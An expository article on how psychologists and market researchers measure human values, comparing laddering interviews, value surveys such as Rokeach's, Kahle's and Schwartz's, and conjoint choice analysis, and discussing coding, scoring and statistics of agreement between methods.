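# Agreement between laddering interviews, value surveys and choices as measures of human values

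## Three ways of finding out what people value

In psychology, a value is a broad goal or standard, such as security or freedom, that a person treats as important across many situations. Nobody can observe a value directly, so psychologists and market researchers work from three kinds of evidence: the reasons people give when an interviewer keeps asking why something matters to them, how they mark a printed list of values, and what they choose. Each kind of evidence has its own methods and, mostly, its own practitioners. Whether the methods would agree about the same person is a question of convergent validity, the degree to which different measures of one thing give the same result.

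### What counts as a value

Milton Rokeach, the American social psychologist who devised one of the best-known value questionnaires, divided values into terminal and instrumental. Terminal values are end states that people strive for, such as wisdom or a world at peace. Instrumental values are modes of conduct, such as honesty or self-control, which may serve as means to those ends. In practice the two kinds are hard to separate. Blok, Brumback and colleagues (1969), in *An Analysis of Change in Student Values During Graduate Social Work Education*, gave Rokeach's questionnaire to social work students and their teachers at Michigan State University. They suspected that the students ranked "helpful" as a goal in itself, while the teachers saw it as a tool of therapy.

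Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose theory now leads the field, counts only desirable goals as values. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) finds no support for including modes of conduct. In his account, values are beliefs tied to feeling. They apply across situations, which separates them from attitudes and norms, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people.

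People also rank their values by importance, and this ranking guides how they act. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve a person's tradition, conformity, security and benevolence values at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Almost any act involves such a trade-off. We can therefore predict little from how much someone cares about tradition unless we also know how much they care about the values that compete with it, and a single act is poor evidence for any one value.

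### Laddering

In a laddering interview, the interviewer starts from a person's preference or action and repeatedly asks why it matters, until the person can go no further. The resulting chain of answers is called a ladder. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) traces the technique to Dennis Hinkle's unpublished 1965 dissertation at Ohio State University. Hinkle was a student of George Kelly, who held that people make sense of the world through pairs of opposites and prefer one pole of each pair. Hinkle asked people why they preferred that pole. Clinicians never settled on formal instructions for laddering, according to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, but their ladders, too, usually end in a statement of values.

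Market researchers Reynolds and Gutman (1988) set out the rules for laddering interviews in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. The interviewer first has the respondent name differences between brands, often by showing three products and asking how two of them are alike and unlike the third. The respondent says which side of the difference is preferable, and the interviewer then repeatedly asks some version of "Why is that important to you?"

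One of their examples concerns wine coolers, light bottled drinks based on wine. A respondent drinks them at weekend parties because they are filling and have less alcohol than a mixed drink. The interviewer asks what good that does among friends. The respondent has never thought about it and does not know. So the interviewer goes back to the most recent party, and the answers start to come: it was going to be a long evening, and the respondent wanted to stay sober enough to talk to people. A guest who gets drunk looks a fool, and the invitations stop. "It's important for me to be part of the group." Written out from bottom to top, the ladder runs:

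less alcohol, filling → avoids getting drunk → able to socialise → sense of belonging

The bottom rung is an attribute of the product, the next two are consequences of drinking it, and the top one is a value. Means-end chain theory, which Jonathan Gutman set out in 1982, treats this sequence as causal. Products are the means, and valued states of being, such as happiness or security, are the ends. Gutman assumed that values play the dominant part in choice, that people group products by their capacity to satisfy needs and values, that all actions have consequences, and that people learn which consequences go with which actions. On this view, nobody wants less alcohol for its own sake. The theory also explains why people accept unpleasant consequences. Students, for example, put up with long hours of study because they expect a sense of achievement. Later writers split the top of the chain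 into instrumental and terminal values, a distinction that Rokeach made and Schwartz dropped.

The party ladder also shows why the method can be criticized, since the respondent had no reason ready and produced one under questioning. Reynolds and Gutman believe such reasons are real but "nonconscious", and that the right prompt brings them out. Critics cited by Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues suspect that repeated "why" questions push people to find respectable arguments for what they do, and so create levels of abstraction that were not there before. The interviewer's techniques do little to settle the matter. Interviewers can stay silent, ask how friends would feel in the same position, ask what would happen without the product, or use the technique Reynolds and Gutman call the most dangerous, which is to confess a personal fact (typically an invented one) to loosen the respondent up.

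A laddering interview usually lasts 60 to 75 minutes. Roughly three-quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest cannot produce more than one.

### Value surveys

In a value survey, everyone rates or ranks the same fixed list of values or value descriptions. The researcher supplies the words.

The Rokeach Value Survey has a list of 18 terminal values and a list of 18 instrumental values, each in alphabetical order with a short gloss ("a comfortable life" is "a prosperous life"). In the 1967 version that Blok and colleagues used, every value came on a gummed label. Respondents ranked the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives, pasting the most important in box 1 and continuing down to the least important in box 18. They could move labels if they changed their minds, but they could not give two values the same rank. The resulting order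 does not show how much more important one value is than another. Because respondents rank the two lists separately, it also cannot show whether a person puts honesty above freedom.

Ranking 36 abstractions is also hard. Among 31 students whose answers Blok and colleagues could match across two rounds a year apart, equality fell from first place to twelfth. The researchers wondered whether the assassination of Martin Luther King, about a month before the first round, had raised equality's initial rank. They also admitted that most people had hurried through the form to get out of class. This small student project is weak evidence, but news events and haste may have affected its rankings. Schwartz separately objects that Rokeach's lists omit tradition and power and are too abstract for less educated respondents.

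The List of Values (LOV) is much shorter. Lynn Kahle developed it partly from Rokeach's survey, and *Using the List of Values (LOV) to Understand Consumers* (Kahle and Kennedy, 1988) presented it to marketers. It has nine items: self-respect, security, warm relationships with others, self-fulfilment, a sense of accomplishment, being well respected, a sense of belonging, fun and enjoyment, and excitement. Respondents usually rate the importance of each on a nine-point scale, then pick the most important one. *Alternative measurement approaches to consumer values* (Beatty, Kahle and colleagues, 1985) includes an early comparison of the LOV with Rokeach's survey.

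The current Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) has 57 items, again in two lists with glosses. McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment*, a version for business students, gives the full instructions. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their own lives, from 0 (not at all important) through 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance), usually giving no more than two values a 7. They use −1 for values opposed to their principles. Before rating anything else, they read the whole list, find the value that matters most and rate it, then find the one they most oppose or, if they oppose none, the least important. This step anchors the ratings, which otherwise tend to crowd at the top of the scale because people find values attractive. The second list phrases values as ways of acting, which still follows Rokeach's layout, although the theory behind the survey departs from his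 in places.

Schwartz then designed a questionnaire that never mentions values. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person in a sentence or two: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." Respondents are asked "How much like you is this person?" and tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They compare the portrait to themselves, rather than themselves to the portrait, so that they focus on the goal it describes and don't think about their other characteristics. Schwartz simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The PVQ has a 40-item version, a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, and a revised 57-item version.

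Both instruments are based on Schwartz's theory, which derives ten basic values from three requirements that every society faces: individuals' biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

| Broad group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
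| | Hedonism (shared with self-enhancement) | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| | Power | Status, control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society |
| | Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to one |
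| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle that follows the order of the table's rows, with the last row next to the first. A person can pursue neighbouring values in the same act, while values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking success tends to be compatible with seeking power and to conflict with looking after others who need help. Seeking novelty undermines old customs. Tradition and conformity are placed together because both require submission to outside expectations. Schwartz reports that data from 67 countries reproduce this basic structure, although people differ considerably in which values they prioritise.

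Arranging values in a circle allows predictions that a plain list does not. If religious people score highest on tradition, their scores on the other values should fall step by step in both directions around the circle, reaching their lowest point at hedonism. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes this as the usual pattern. The division into ten values is a matter of convenience, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19.

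A fixed list of values could miss something people care about. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought were missing from the SVS, and these correlated as expected with the ten existing values. This is decent evidence that the SVS has no large gaps. It shows less about which values a person would mention unprompted, because the added items were still presented on a form.

The survey scores are less precise than the theory behind them. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items for one value correlate more strongly, averages .61 for the SVS, .57 for the 21-item PVQ and .77 for the revised version. Alpha is lower partly because Schwartz deliberately chose varied items to cover broad values. Still, two measures cannot correlate strongly when either contains a lot of noise, which limits any comparison between a value survey and another method.

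### Conjoint analysis and revealed choice

The third approach puts no question about values to anyone. In conjoint analysis people judge or choose between described options, and the researcher estimates from this how much each feature matters to them. Suppose a drinks company varies the alcohol content, bottle size and price of a wine cooler. The simplest model gives every option a utility, a number for its attractiveness to the chooser:

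U = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + ε

Each x describes a feature of the option (x₁ is 1 if the cooler is low in alcohol and 0 otherwise). Each b is a part-worth, an estimate of how much that feature contributes to the option's attractiveness. The last term, ε, is noise, which covers everything the listed features leave out, including the chooser's mood and inattention. The chooser takes the option with the highest total.

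Suppose the part-worths are 0.8 for low alcohol, 0.3 for a small bottle and −0.6 for an extra dollar on the price. A cooler with all three features then scores 0.5 before noise, against 0 for a cooler with none of them. Under the most common assumption about the noise, which gives the logit model, the chance of choosing the first cooler is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 per cent. The analyst works backwards from many observed choices to find the part-worths that make those choices most probable. Because the researcher designs the options, low alcohol can appear as often with a high price as with a low one, which lets the analyst separate the weights of different features. The weights are measured relative to the noise, however, so someone who chooses carelessly will appear to care less about everything.

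A revealed choice is a choice made in real life or with real consequences, used as evidence of what the chooser wants. Analysts can fit the same equation to supermarket receipts, which have the advantage of recording purchases made with real money. But the analyst no longer controls the options. If every low-alcohol cooler in the shop comes in a small bottle, data from that shop can't separate the effects of the two features. Receipts also don't record which other drinks the shopper noticed or what the shopper could afford.

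Even perfectly estimated part-worths measure how much people value a product's features but don't explain why. Reynolds and Gutman's party guest wanted less alcohol in order to belong. Another of their respondents drinks coolers after work because they are filling and easy to stop drinking, whereas with beer he keeps drinking and falls asleep early. He wants to be awake to talk to his wife once the children are in bed, and his ladder ends in a good family life. These two respondents could have identical part-worths for a less alcoholic drink, and a conjoint study would not distinguish them. A third respondent always bought the 12-ounce bottle "out of habit", but under further questioning mentioned leftover drink getting warm, wasted money and a sense of responsibility for the family budget. The purchases alone would have shown a strong preference for small bottles but not the concern for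 the family behind it.

### Macro and micro

Laddering therefore yields a set of named reasons with links between them, a value survey yields a score or rank for every value on the list, and choices yield weights on features. Researchers saw early on that the first two might not agree. Reynolds (1985), in *Implications for value research*, contrasted "macro" approaches to consumer values with the "micro" approach of the means-end model. The macro example was VALS, a scheme from the Stanford Research Institute that used survey answers to sort consumers into ready-made groups. An advertiser could then target one group, as the brokerage Merrill Lynch did when it used a solitary bull to appeal to "achievers".

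Reynolds's objection, as he and Gutman restated it three years later, was that such groupings look plausible but leave out how the concrete aspects of a product fit into people's lives. They were recommending a method of their own, but the objection is fair. A survey score for self-esteem would not have revealed the link to flavoured chips that a woman described in one of their snack studies. Her ladder went from flavoured chips to strong taste, to eating less, to not getting fat, to a better figure and then to self-esteem.

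The two methods can also differ because a value survey asks about life as a whole, while a laddering interview starts from a particular product, such as a drink or a bag of chips. The party guest might rank belonging halfway down a list of guiding principles and still mention it when explaining the choice of a wine cooler, because people go to parties for company. Both answers could be accurate, so a mismatch between them would not by itself show that either method had failed.

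The methods also name values differently. Reynolds and Gutman's wine cooler example uses four values: accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem. Belonging is one of the nine items on Kahle's list but is not on Rokeach's lists, and Schwartz and colleagues treat it as an expression of personal security. Self-respect, which Rokeach glosses as self-esteem, appears on the SVS, but Schwartz does not use it to score the ten values. To test whether a ladder and a survey agree, researchers must first decide which survey score to compare with a word like "belonging".

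## Turning ladders, ratings and choices into comparable scores

A value survey yields numbers as soon as people have filled it in. Before researchers can compare a laddering interview with a survey, they have to transcribe it, code the answers, match the codes at the top of the ladders to the survey's categories, and score them. Each step loses information, and some can change which value ranks highest.

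### From talk to codes

Information is lost as soon as an interview is transcribed. The party guest's written ladder runs smoothly from less alcohol to belonging and doesn't show the prompting it took. Translation adds to the problem. In *How personal and social-focused values shape the purchase intention for organic food*, Winterstein, Zhu and Habisch (2024) interviewed 31 buyers of organic food in Germany and 30 in Thailand. The Germans spoke German, and two bilingual researchers translated their ladders into English. The Thai interviews were in English, so the interviewees presumably translated their own thoughts as they talked.

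Coding means giving one label to answers that mean the same thing. Without it, few people's answers would match. Reynolds and Gutman put "not too tired", "not too drunk", "don't say dumb things" and "don't get numb" under the code "avoiding the negatives of alcohol", because each answer alone would have been too rare to be kept in the analysis. They warn that a code can become so broad that it loses its meaning.

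Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, separate coding from what they call condensing, which puts different or even opposite answers under one heading. They interviewed 31 Ugandan farmers about where they get banana plants. After merging "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type", they could still see that farmers linked the type of plant to disease resistance, but not that farmers liked traditional plants for their taste and long life and improved ones for their big bunches. Condensing would do more damage at the top of a ladder. A code called "tradition" covering both respect for custom and the wish to escape it would be useless for comparison with a survey, where the two attitudes get opposite scores.

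The coder also has to decide which answers in a ladder count as values. For some of the farmers, "expanding the farm" was the goal, and for others it was a way to earn more money. In the German organic food interviews, the most common answer was "health benefits", with 37 mentions. Winterstein and colleagues classed it as a consequence but classed "long life", with seven mentions, as a value. A buyer whose ladder stopped at health therefore added nothing to the list of values.

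### Matching codes to Schwartz's values

The organic food interviews lasted 17 minutes on average, far less than the hour or more that Reynolds and Gutman consider standard. The interviewer asked for three attributes that influenced the choice of organic food, then for their consequences, and then about lifestyle and goals until a value emerged. Two researchers coded the answers, agreed on about 85 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. They dropped codes with fewer than five mentions, took the five most frequent values in each country and matched each to one of Schwartz's 19 values.

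| Code | Assigned to | Mentions, Germany | Mentions, Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health of environment | Universalism (nature) | 19 | 5 |
| Social responsibility | Universalism (concern for others) | 17 | – |
| Responsibility for family | Benevolence (caring) | – | 11 |
| Quality of personal life | Hedonism | 12 | 33 |
| Long life | Hedonism | 7 | – |
| Personal well-being | Security (personal) | 11 | 26 |
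| Secure future | Security (personal) | – | 10 |
| Self-fulfilment | Achievement | – | 16 |

*A dash means that the code is not among those with at least five mentions in that country.*

Few people would dispute the first row. But "long life" was assigned to hedonism, which Schwartz's theory defines as pleasure, and it would fit personal security at least as well. "Self-fulfilment" was assigned to achievement, which the theory defines as success by social standards, although interviewees meant that they could achieve or buy what they wanted. These decisions can change which value ranks higher. In Germany, hedonism has 19 mentions and personal security 11, but moving "long life" to personal security would give security 18 and hedonism 12. Agreement between coders was 85 per cent for the original codes, but Winterstein and colleagues report no such check on the assignment of those codes to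 Schwartz's values.

Pooling codes can also change the order of values. In Thailand, the two codes assigned to personal security have 36 mentions together, more than the 33 for "Quality of personal life", which was assigned to hedonism and was the most frequent single code.

Comparing broader categories of values gives a more robust result. Winterstein and colleagues conclude that Thai buyers had more personal motives and German buyers more social ones. By the assignments in the table, values with a personal focus account for 85 of the 96 Thai mentions of top-five values and 30 of the 66 German ones. Reassigning any single value would not close this gap, including responsibility for family, which the article lists as social in one place and personal in another. However, the gap may not reflect a difference between the two countries, because the Thai sample began with the researchers' own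 colleagues and friends, and the researchers suspect that some Germans gave socially approved answers.

### When the codebook guarantees the fit

All eight codes fit into Schwartz's scheme, but this doesn't show that laddering agrees with his surveys, because nobody in the study filled in a value survey. Winterstein and colleagues used the theory to interpret the answers and did not set out to test it. A coder with 19 categories that span most of human motivation, and no "other" category, will be able to classify every answer. The codes would have fit just as well if the same buyers' survey scores had shown the opposite priorities.

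The researchers took even the original codes from earlier studies wherever they could, including several laddering studies of organic food, so some resemblance to earlier findings was built in. Two codes that were awkward to place, "trust in institutional setting" (five mentions in Thailand) and "respect for animals" (six in Germany), missed the top five, so nobody had to decide where they belonged.

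The fit counts as evidence only if it could have failed. Coders could include an "other" category and report how much they put in it. They could set the assignment rules before the interviews, and a second team that hasn't seen any survey results could repeat the work. Repeating the assignment with a different list, such as Kahle's, would also be a useful check. Still, having few answers in "other" would show only that the survey's vocabulary is broad enough to describe what people say in interviews. To find out whether the methods agree, researchers also need survey scores, preferably from the same people.

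### Three ways to score a ladder

The simplest score, mentions, is the number of people who named a value. Frequency counts every occurrence, including repeats by the same person. The Thai figures above must be frequencies, since one of them is 33 and there were only 30 people. Connectedness counts the means-end links that a value has with other concepts. In Reynolds and Gutman's invented data for 67 wine cooler drinkers, belonging has 20 direct links leading into it and family life has nine, so they suggest that belonging may be the core value for that product.

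Kilwinger and van Dam found that the values left in their results depended on whether they counted the people who made a link or every occurrence of it. Their farmers produced about 16 ladders each. When two ladders from the same farmer meet at, say, higher income, everything above that point can repeat, so counting occurrences favours whatever is near the top. They had coded 25 values and, as is usual, discarded links below a cut-off, which they set so that both methods kept roughly an eighth of all links. Counting occurrences preserved 15 of the 25 values, and counting people preserved six. The laddering program LADDERMAP counts a link once per person, while LADDERUX counts every repeat. According to Kilwinger and van Dam, most published studies don't report which method they used.

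Some evidence supports connectedness as a measure of a concept's importance. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, began with laddering interviews in which 20 Dutch students explained their preferences among employers. They then sent other students a questionnaire about the 11 concepts that had most often appeared as ends. For every pair of concepts, 136 of them marked whether each led to the other. They also rated how important each concept was. Across the 11 concepts, importance correlated 0.74 with the total number of links, 0.60 with the number of times a concept had served as an end in the interviews, and −0.09 with its height on the map drawn from the ladders. "Get far in your career", for instance, stood high on the map but had few links and a lower importance rating.

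That last figure is awkward for a method that treats the top of the ladder as what matters most. Van Rekom and Wierenga suspect that the order of the rungs is partly a product of the interview, because its questions only go up the ladder. When students could mark links in both directions, they often did, and on average a link one way roughly tripled the odds of a link back. The case for connectedness is weaker than 0.74 suggests, though, because that score came from the questionnaire rather than from ladders. The 0.60 did come from ladders, but with only 11 concepts it is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

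None of these ladder scores can show how much a person cares about a value they didn't mention. On the Schwartz Value Survey, a person can rate tradition 0 if it is unimportant to them, or −1 if they oppose it. A ladder records only whether tradition came up. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who both say that using less pesticide saves money, while only one group adds that it is better for health. The other group may care less about health, but it may also not know that pesticides are harmful, or it may consist of organic farmers who never think about pesticides. An unmentioned value is therefore missing data, and scoring it as zero records a low rating that the person never gave.

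The same mistake can affect the results for a whole country. The organic food article describes "health of environment" as absent in Thailand, but interviewees there mentioned it five times, and it was missing only from the top five.

Scoring unmentioned values as zero also gives higher scores to people who talk more. A respondent who produces only one ladder will usually name one value, while a more fluent respondent may name three. Dividing each person's mentions by the number of ladders reduces this advantage. Asking directly about the values that did not come up would reduce it further, but would turn the interview into a survey.

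### Ratings and choices need adjusting too

Some people rate every value highly. Someone who rates security 5 and everything else 3 puts security higher relative to other values than someone who rates every value 6. Schwartz's theory is about priorities, so he recommends correcting for each person's average rating. The corrected scores cannot show whether one person cares more than another about values in general.

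Part-worths have a similar problem, because careless choosers get smaller weights on everything. Analysts often convert the weights to shares of their total size. The wine cooler weights of 0.8 for low alcohol, 0.3 for a small bottle and −0.6 for an extra dollar add up to 1.7, ignoring the minus sign, so the shares are 47, 18 and 35 per cent. A chooser whose weights were all half as large would have the same shares. But the shares depend on the options in the study, and a price difference of three dollars would have made price look far more important. Like part-worths, shares also describe features rather than values.

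### Agreement about a group and agreement about its members

Suppose six people take part in a laddering interview and then rate three values from 0 to 7. The ratings below are invented, and an asterisk marks a value the person named in the interview.

| Person | Security | Benevolence | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6* | 4* | 5 |
| Bo | 5* | 5 | 5* |
| Cem | 7* | 5* | 3 |
| Dina | 6* | 5 | 4 |
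| Eli | 5 | 6* | 4 |
| Fay | 7 | 5 | 3* |
| **People who named it** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Mean rating, everyone** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Mean rating, those who named it** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Mean rating, those who did not** | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Four people named security, three named benevolence and two named achievement. The mean ratings fall in the same order, so the two methods' rankings agree perfectly at group level. An advertiser choosing which value to feature on a poster could use either method.

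At the person level, whether someone named a value in the interview does not predict how highly they rated it. The four people who named security rated it 6 on average, and so did the two who didn't. The other two values show the same pattern. Fay, for example, talked about achievement but gave it her lowest rating. Correcting for each person's average rating would not help, because all six people have the same average.

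Two methods can also put values in different orders for a group yet still tend to pick out the same people. For example, nearly everyone might rate benevolence highly but seldom mention it when discussing drinks, while the few who do mention it rate it even higher. Van Rekom and Wierenga's correlations compare concepts, not students, so they are evidence only about the group.

### Measuring agreement

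For two orderings of values the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's ranks under the two methods. In the example every d is zero, so ρ is 1. If benevolence had ranked above security in the survey, ρ would be 0.5. With three values, a perfect match occurs by chance one time in six, however many people take part, because the sample for this statistic is the values rather than the people.

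Cohen's kappa suits yes-or-no judgements about individuals. It compares the observed share of agreement, p, with the share expected by chance, c:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To calculate it for the example, we have to decide which ratings count as holding security strongly. With a threshold of 6, the interview and the survey agree about four people out of six. Chance would give 56 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.25. With a threshold of 7, they agree about two people, and kappa falls to −0.20. A published kappa of this kind means little unless the researchers chose the threshold beforehand.

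Kappa also measures agreement between coders better than a plain percentage does, because it corrects for chance agreement. Two coders who each put half of the answers under "personal" and half under "social" would agree half the time by guessing, so 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With dozens of codes, as in the organic food study, guessing produces much less agreement, so the correction is small.

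A more demanding test is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Measuring three values by two methods gives each person six scores, and there are 15 correlations between those scores. Three of these correlations pair a value with itself across methods, such as security in the ladders with security in the survey. These three should be high and should exceed the correlations between different values. Talkative people name more of everything, and generous raters score everything highly, so two unrelated values can correlate merely because the same method measured both. Schwartz's circle complicates the test because, in his theory, neighbours such as security and conformity should correlate, so values from opposite sides of the circle make a fairer comparison.

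Noise lowers all person-level correlations. The reliability of a score is the proportion of its variation that reflects real differences between people and not random error. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If a ladder score has a reliability of 0.5 and a survey score 0.7, two methods that measured exactly the same thing would still correlate at only about 0.59, the square root of 0.5 × 0.7. Dividing an observed correlation by 0.59 removes the bias caused by unreliability, so an observed 0.30 would imply a true correlation of about 0.51. The correction also widens the margin of error. In a sample of 60 people, an observed 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.52, which becomes 0.08 to 0.87 after the division.

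The reliability estimate must also account for changes in a respondent's answers over time. Two coders may agree about every line of a transcript, but the respondent might still name different values next month, and only a second interview could detect that. Random error is nearly eight times smaller in the mean of 60 people than in one person's score, so agreement between methods is easier to obtain for groups than for individuals, even when both methods are sound.

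Scoring values by whether people name them further lowers the maximum possible correlation. Suppose people name a value exactly when their importance score for it exceeds some cut-off, and these scores follow a bell curve. Then, even without noise, the correlation between naming and importance cannot exceed about 0.80 when half the sample names the value, or about 0.58 when one in ten does.

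## How well value surveys agree with one another

If a person's ladders and survey scores disagree, laddering may be measuring something other than values, or the survey may be measuring values badly. Comparing surveys with each other helps to separate these explanations. If two surveys of the same values agree only partly, we should not expect a laddering interview about a product such as wine coolers to match either of them perfectly.

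### Two surveys of the same values

Comparing Kahle's List of Values with Rokeach's survey requires deciding which items correspond, even though Kahle drew on Rokeach's survey in developing the list. *Interpreting Kahle's List of Values* (Thompson, 2009) matches "being respected" with Rokeach's "social recognition", "security" with both "family security" and "national security", and "self-fulfilment" with "inner harmony", though the last match is questionable.

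Beatty and colleagues concluded that the two surveys had both convergent and discriminant validity. Discriminant validity means that scores for the same value correlate more strongly across methods than scores for different values do. Two surveys could meet this modest standard with correlations of 0.4. Campbell and Fiske wrote in *Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that one version of the standard was almost too obvious to state, but that published measures frequently failed it.

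Schwartz's two instruments also meet the standard. *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, 2001) compared the Schwartz Value Survey with the Portrait Values Questionnaire in 200 Israeli students. Ten values give ten correlations between matching scores and 90 between non-matching ones, so this is a harder test than one with three or four values.

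Bouman, Steg and Kiers (2018) show in *Measuring Values in Environmental Research* how closely two value surveys can agree. They rewrote a short environmental version of the Schwartz survey as portraits, keeping each item's content as similar as they could, and 53 Dutch volunteers filled in both versions online in random order. The last column of the table corrects for unreliability as in the previous section, using Cronbach's alpha to estimate reliability.

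| Values | Correlation between versions | Alpha, direct ratings | Alpha, portraits | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biospheric (care for nature) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Altruistic | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Hedonic | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Egoistic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Two of the figures exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, probably because the sample was small and because alpha understates reliability when a scale's items are deliberately varied. People also answered both versions in one sitting, so a passing mood could have affected both. Still, noise seems to account for most of the disagreement. The group's values also came out in the same order on both versions, with hedonic values first, followed by altruistic, biospheric and egoistic ones.

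Single items agreed less reliably than whole scales. The correlation between an item and its portrait was 0.86 for "ambitious" but only 0.31 for "influential". The direct item "self-indulgent (doing pleasant things)" correlated more strongly with the portrait of someone who enjoys life's pleasures (0.67) than with its own (0.49). With 53 people, some of this variation is chance. But a ladder ends in a word or short phrase, which is more like a single item than a scale, so the item correlations may be the more realistic guide to the agreement laddering can achieve.

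A correlation of 0.4 between ladders and a value survey would be respectable. Suppose two good surveys correlate at 0.7, and that a ladder is just as good as a survey but records only whether a person named the value. By the limits given in the previous section, the expected correlation falls to about 0.56 if half the sample names the value (0.7 × 0.80), and to about 0.41 if one person in ten does (0.7 × 0.58).

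### Ranking, rating and best-worst scaling

Surveys also differ in whether respondents rate or rank the values on the list. When rating, respondents judge each value separately and can give several the same score. When ranking, they compare the values with one another and can't leave ties. Ranking takes roughly three times as long as rating, by one 1979 estimate, and it becomes laborious with a long list.

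Best-worst scaling is a compromise. Respondents see a series of small sets and pick the most and the least important item in each. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, used 11 sets of five or six values, with three of Schwartz's items standing for each value ("successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement, for example). The score is simple:

score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

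If a value appears six times and the respondent picks it as most important four times and as least important once, it scores (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to +1, and no respondent can give every value a high score.

Whether people rate or rank values barely affects the order of values for a group. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two formats using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, which questions a national sample of American adults. Some respondents rated 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Others ranked the same qualities by picking the three most desirable and the three least important, and then the top and bottom one. A longer account of the experiment, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives results for 973 parents. In both formats, honesty came first and "acting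 like a child should" came last, and the rank correlation across all 13 qualities was 0.966.

Lee and colleagues found much the same with Schwartz's values. They randomly assigned members of a Western Australian consumer panel to either the ordinary rating survey (202 people) or the best-worst task (404 people). Benevolence ranked first in both groups, and stimulation, tradition and power ranked last in the same order. The rank correlation between the two methods, calculated from the article's mean scores, is about 0.96. Most of the disagreement is in the upper middle of the list, where universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all had a mean rating of 4.36 and only the best-worst task separated them to any extent.

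### Why the same values correlate differently

The choice between ratings and rankings matters much more for the relationships between values. Parents who rated self-direction highly in a child also tended to rate conformity highly, and the two underlying factors correlated +0.68. In the rankings, the same two groups of qualities sat at opposite ends of a single dimension. The two formats would therefore lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether parents who want independent children also want obedient ones.

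Both results are partly artefacts. Some people use the top of a rating scale for everything, which pushes all the correlations up. With invented numbers, suppose that two values really correlate −0.3 and that each has a variance of 1. Every respondent then adds a personal baseline to both ratings, and these baselines have a variance of 3 and nothing to do with the values themselves. The ratings will correlate

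(−0.3 + 3) / (1 + 3) ≈ 0.68

so a mild conflict between two values turns into a strong positive relationship. Rankings have the reverse problem. Moving one item up pushes another down, so the average correlation between items has to be negative, whatever people think. Subtracting each person's average rating, as Schwartz recommends, removes the baseline but brings in the same arithmetic constraint.

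Researchers still disagree about whether ranking or rating comes closer to what people value. In the American data, parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44 per cent of the variation in preference for self-direction over conformity when parents ranked the qualities, and 27 per cent when they rated them. That favours ranking, although the one-dimensional model fitted the rankings rather poorly. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) concluded the opposite. They had the same people rank and rate 42 values, then give their views on 30 controversial issues and on the ethics of 74 kinds of behaviour. Overall, ratings predicted these views better than rankings did.

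Maio and colleagues also found that the advantage of ratings over rankings lay among people who gave many of the values the same rating. If someone really cares equally about ten values, a ranking makes them invent an order, and the invented part predicts nothing. But identical ratings can also come from respondents who aren't trying. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, a later analysis of 466 adults from the 1980 survey, could explain part of the gap between the formats by allowing for people who rate everything alike.

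Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, studied this group more closely. They asked 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel to rate or rank 17 aspects of a job, then asked them again at least two months later, using the same format for some and the other format for the rest. In both formats, one group of people favoured intrinsic rewards, such as interesting work, and another favoured extrinsic ones, such as pay. The ratings also revealed a group that hardly distinguished between the items, which rankings can't detect. The rankings had a bias of their own, because an item's place in the list affected how often people chose it. Work values are narrower than the values on Schwartz's list, but the result suggests that people with clear priorities express them in either format.

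Best-worst scores also fit Schwartz's theory better than uncorrected ratings do. Lee and colleagues mapped the correlations between the ten values and compared the values' order around the map with the circle that the theory predicts. The best-worst scores matched the predicted order at 0.99, against 0.73 for the uncorrected ratings, which put achievement and security on the wrong side of the circle. The best-worst questionnaire also took 12 minutes less.

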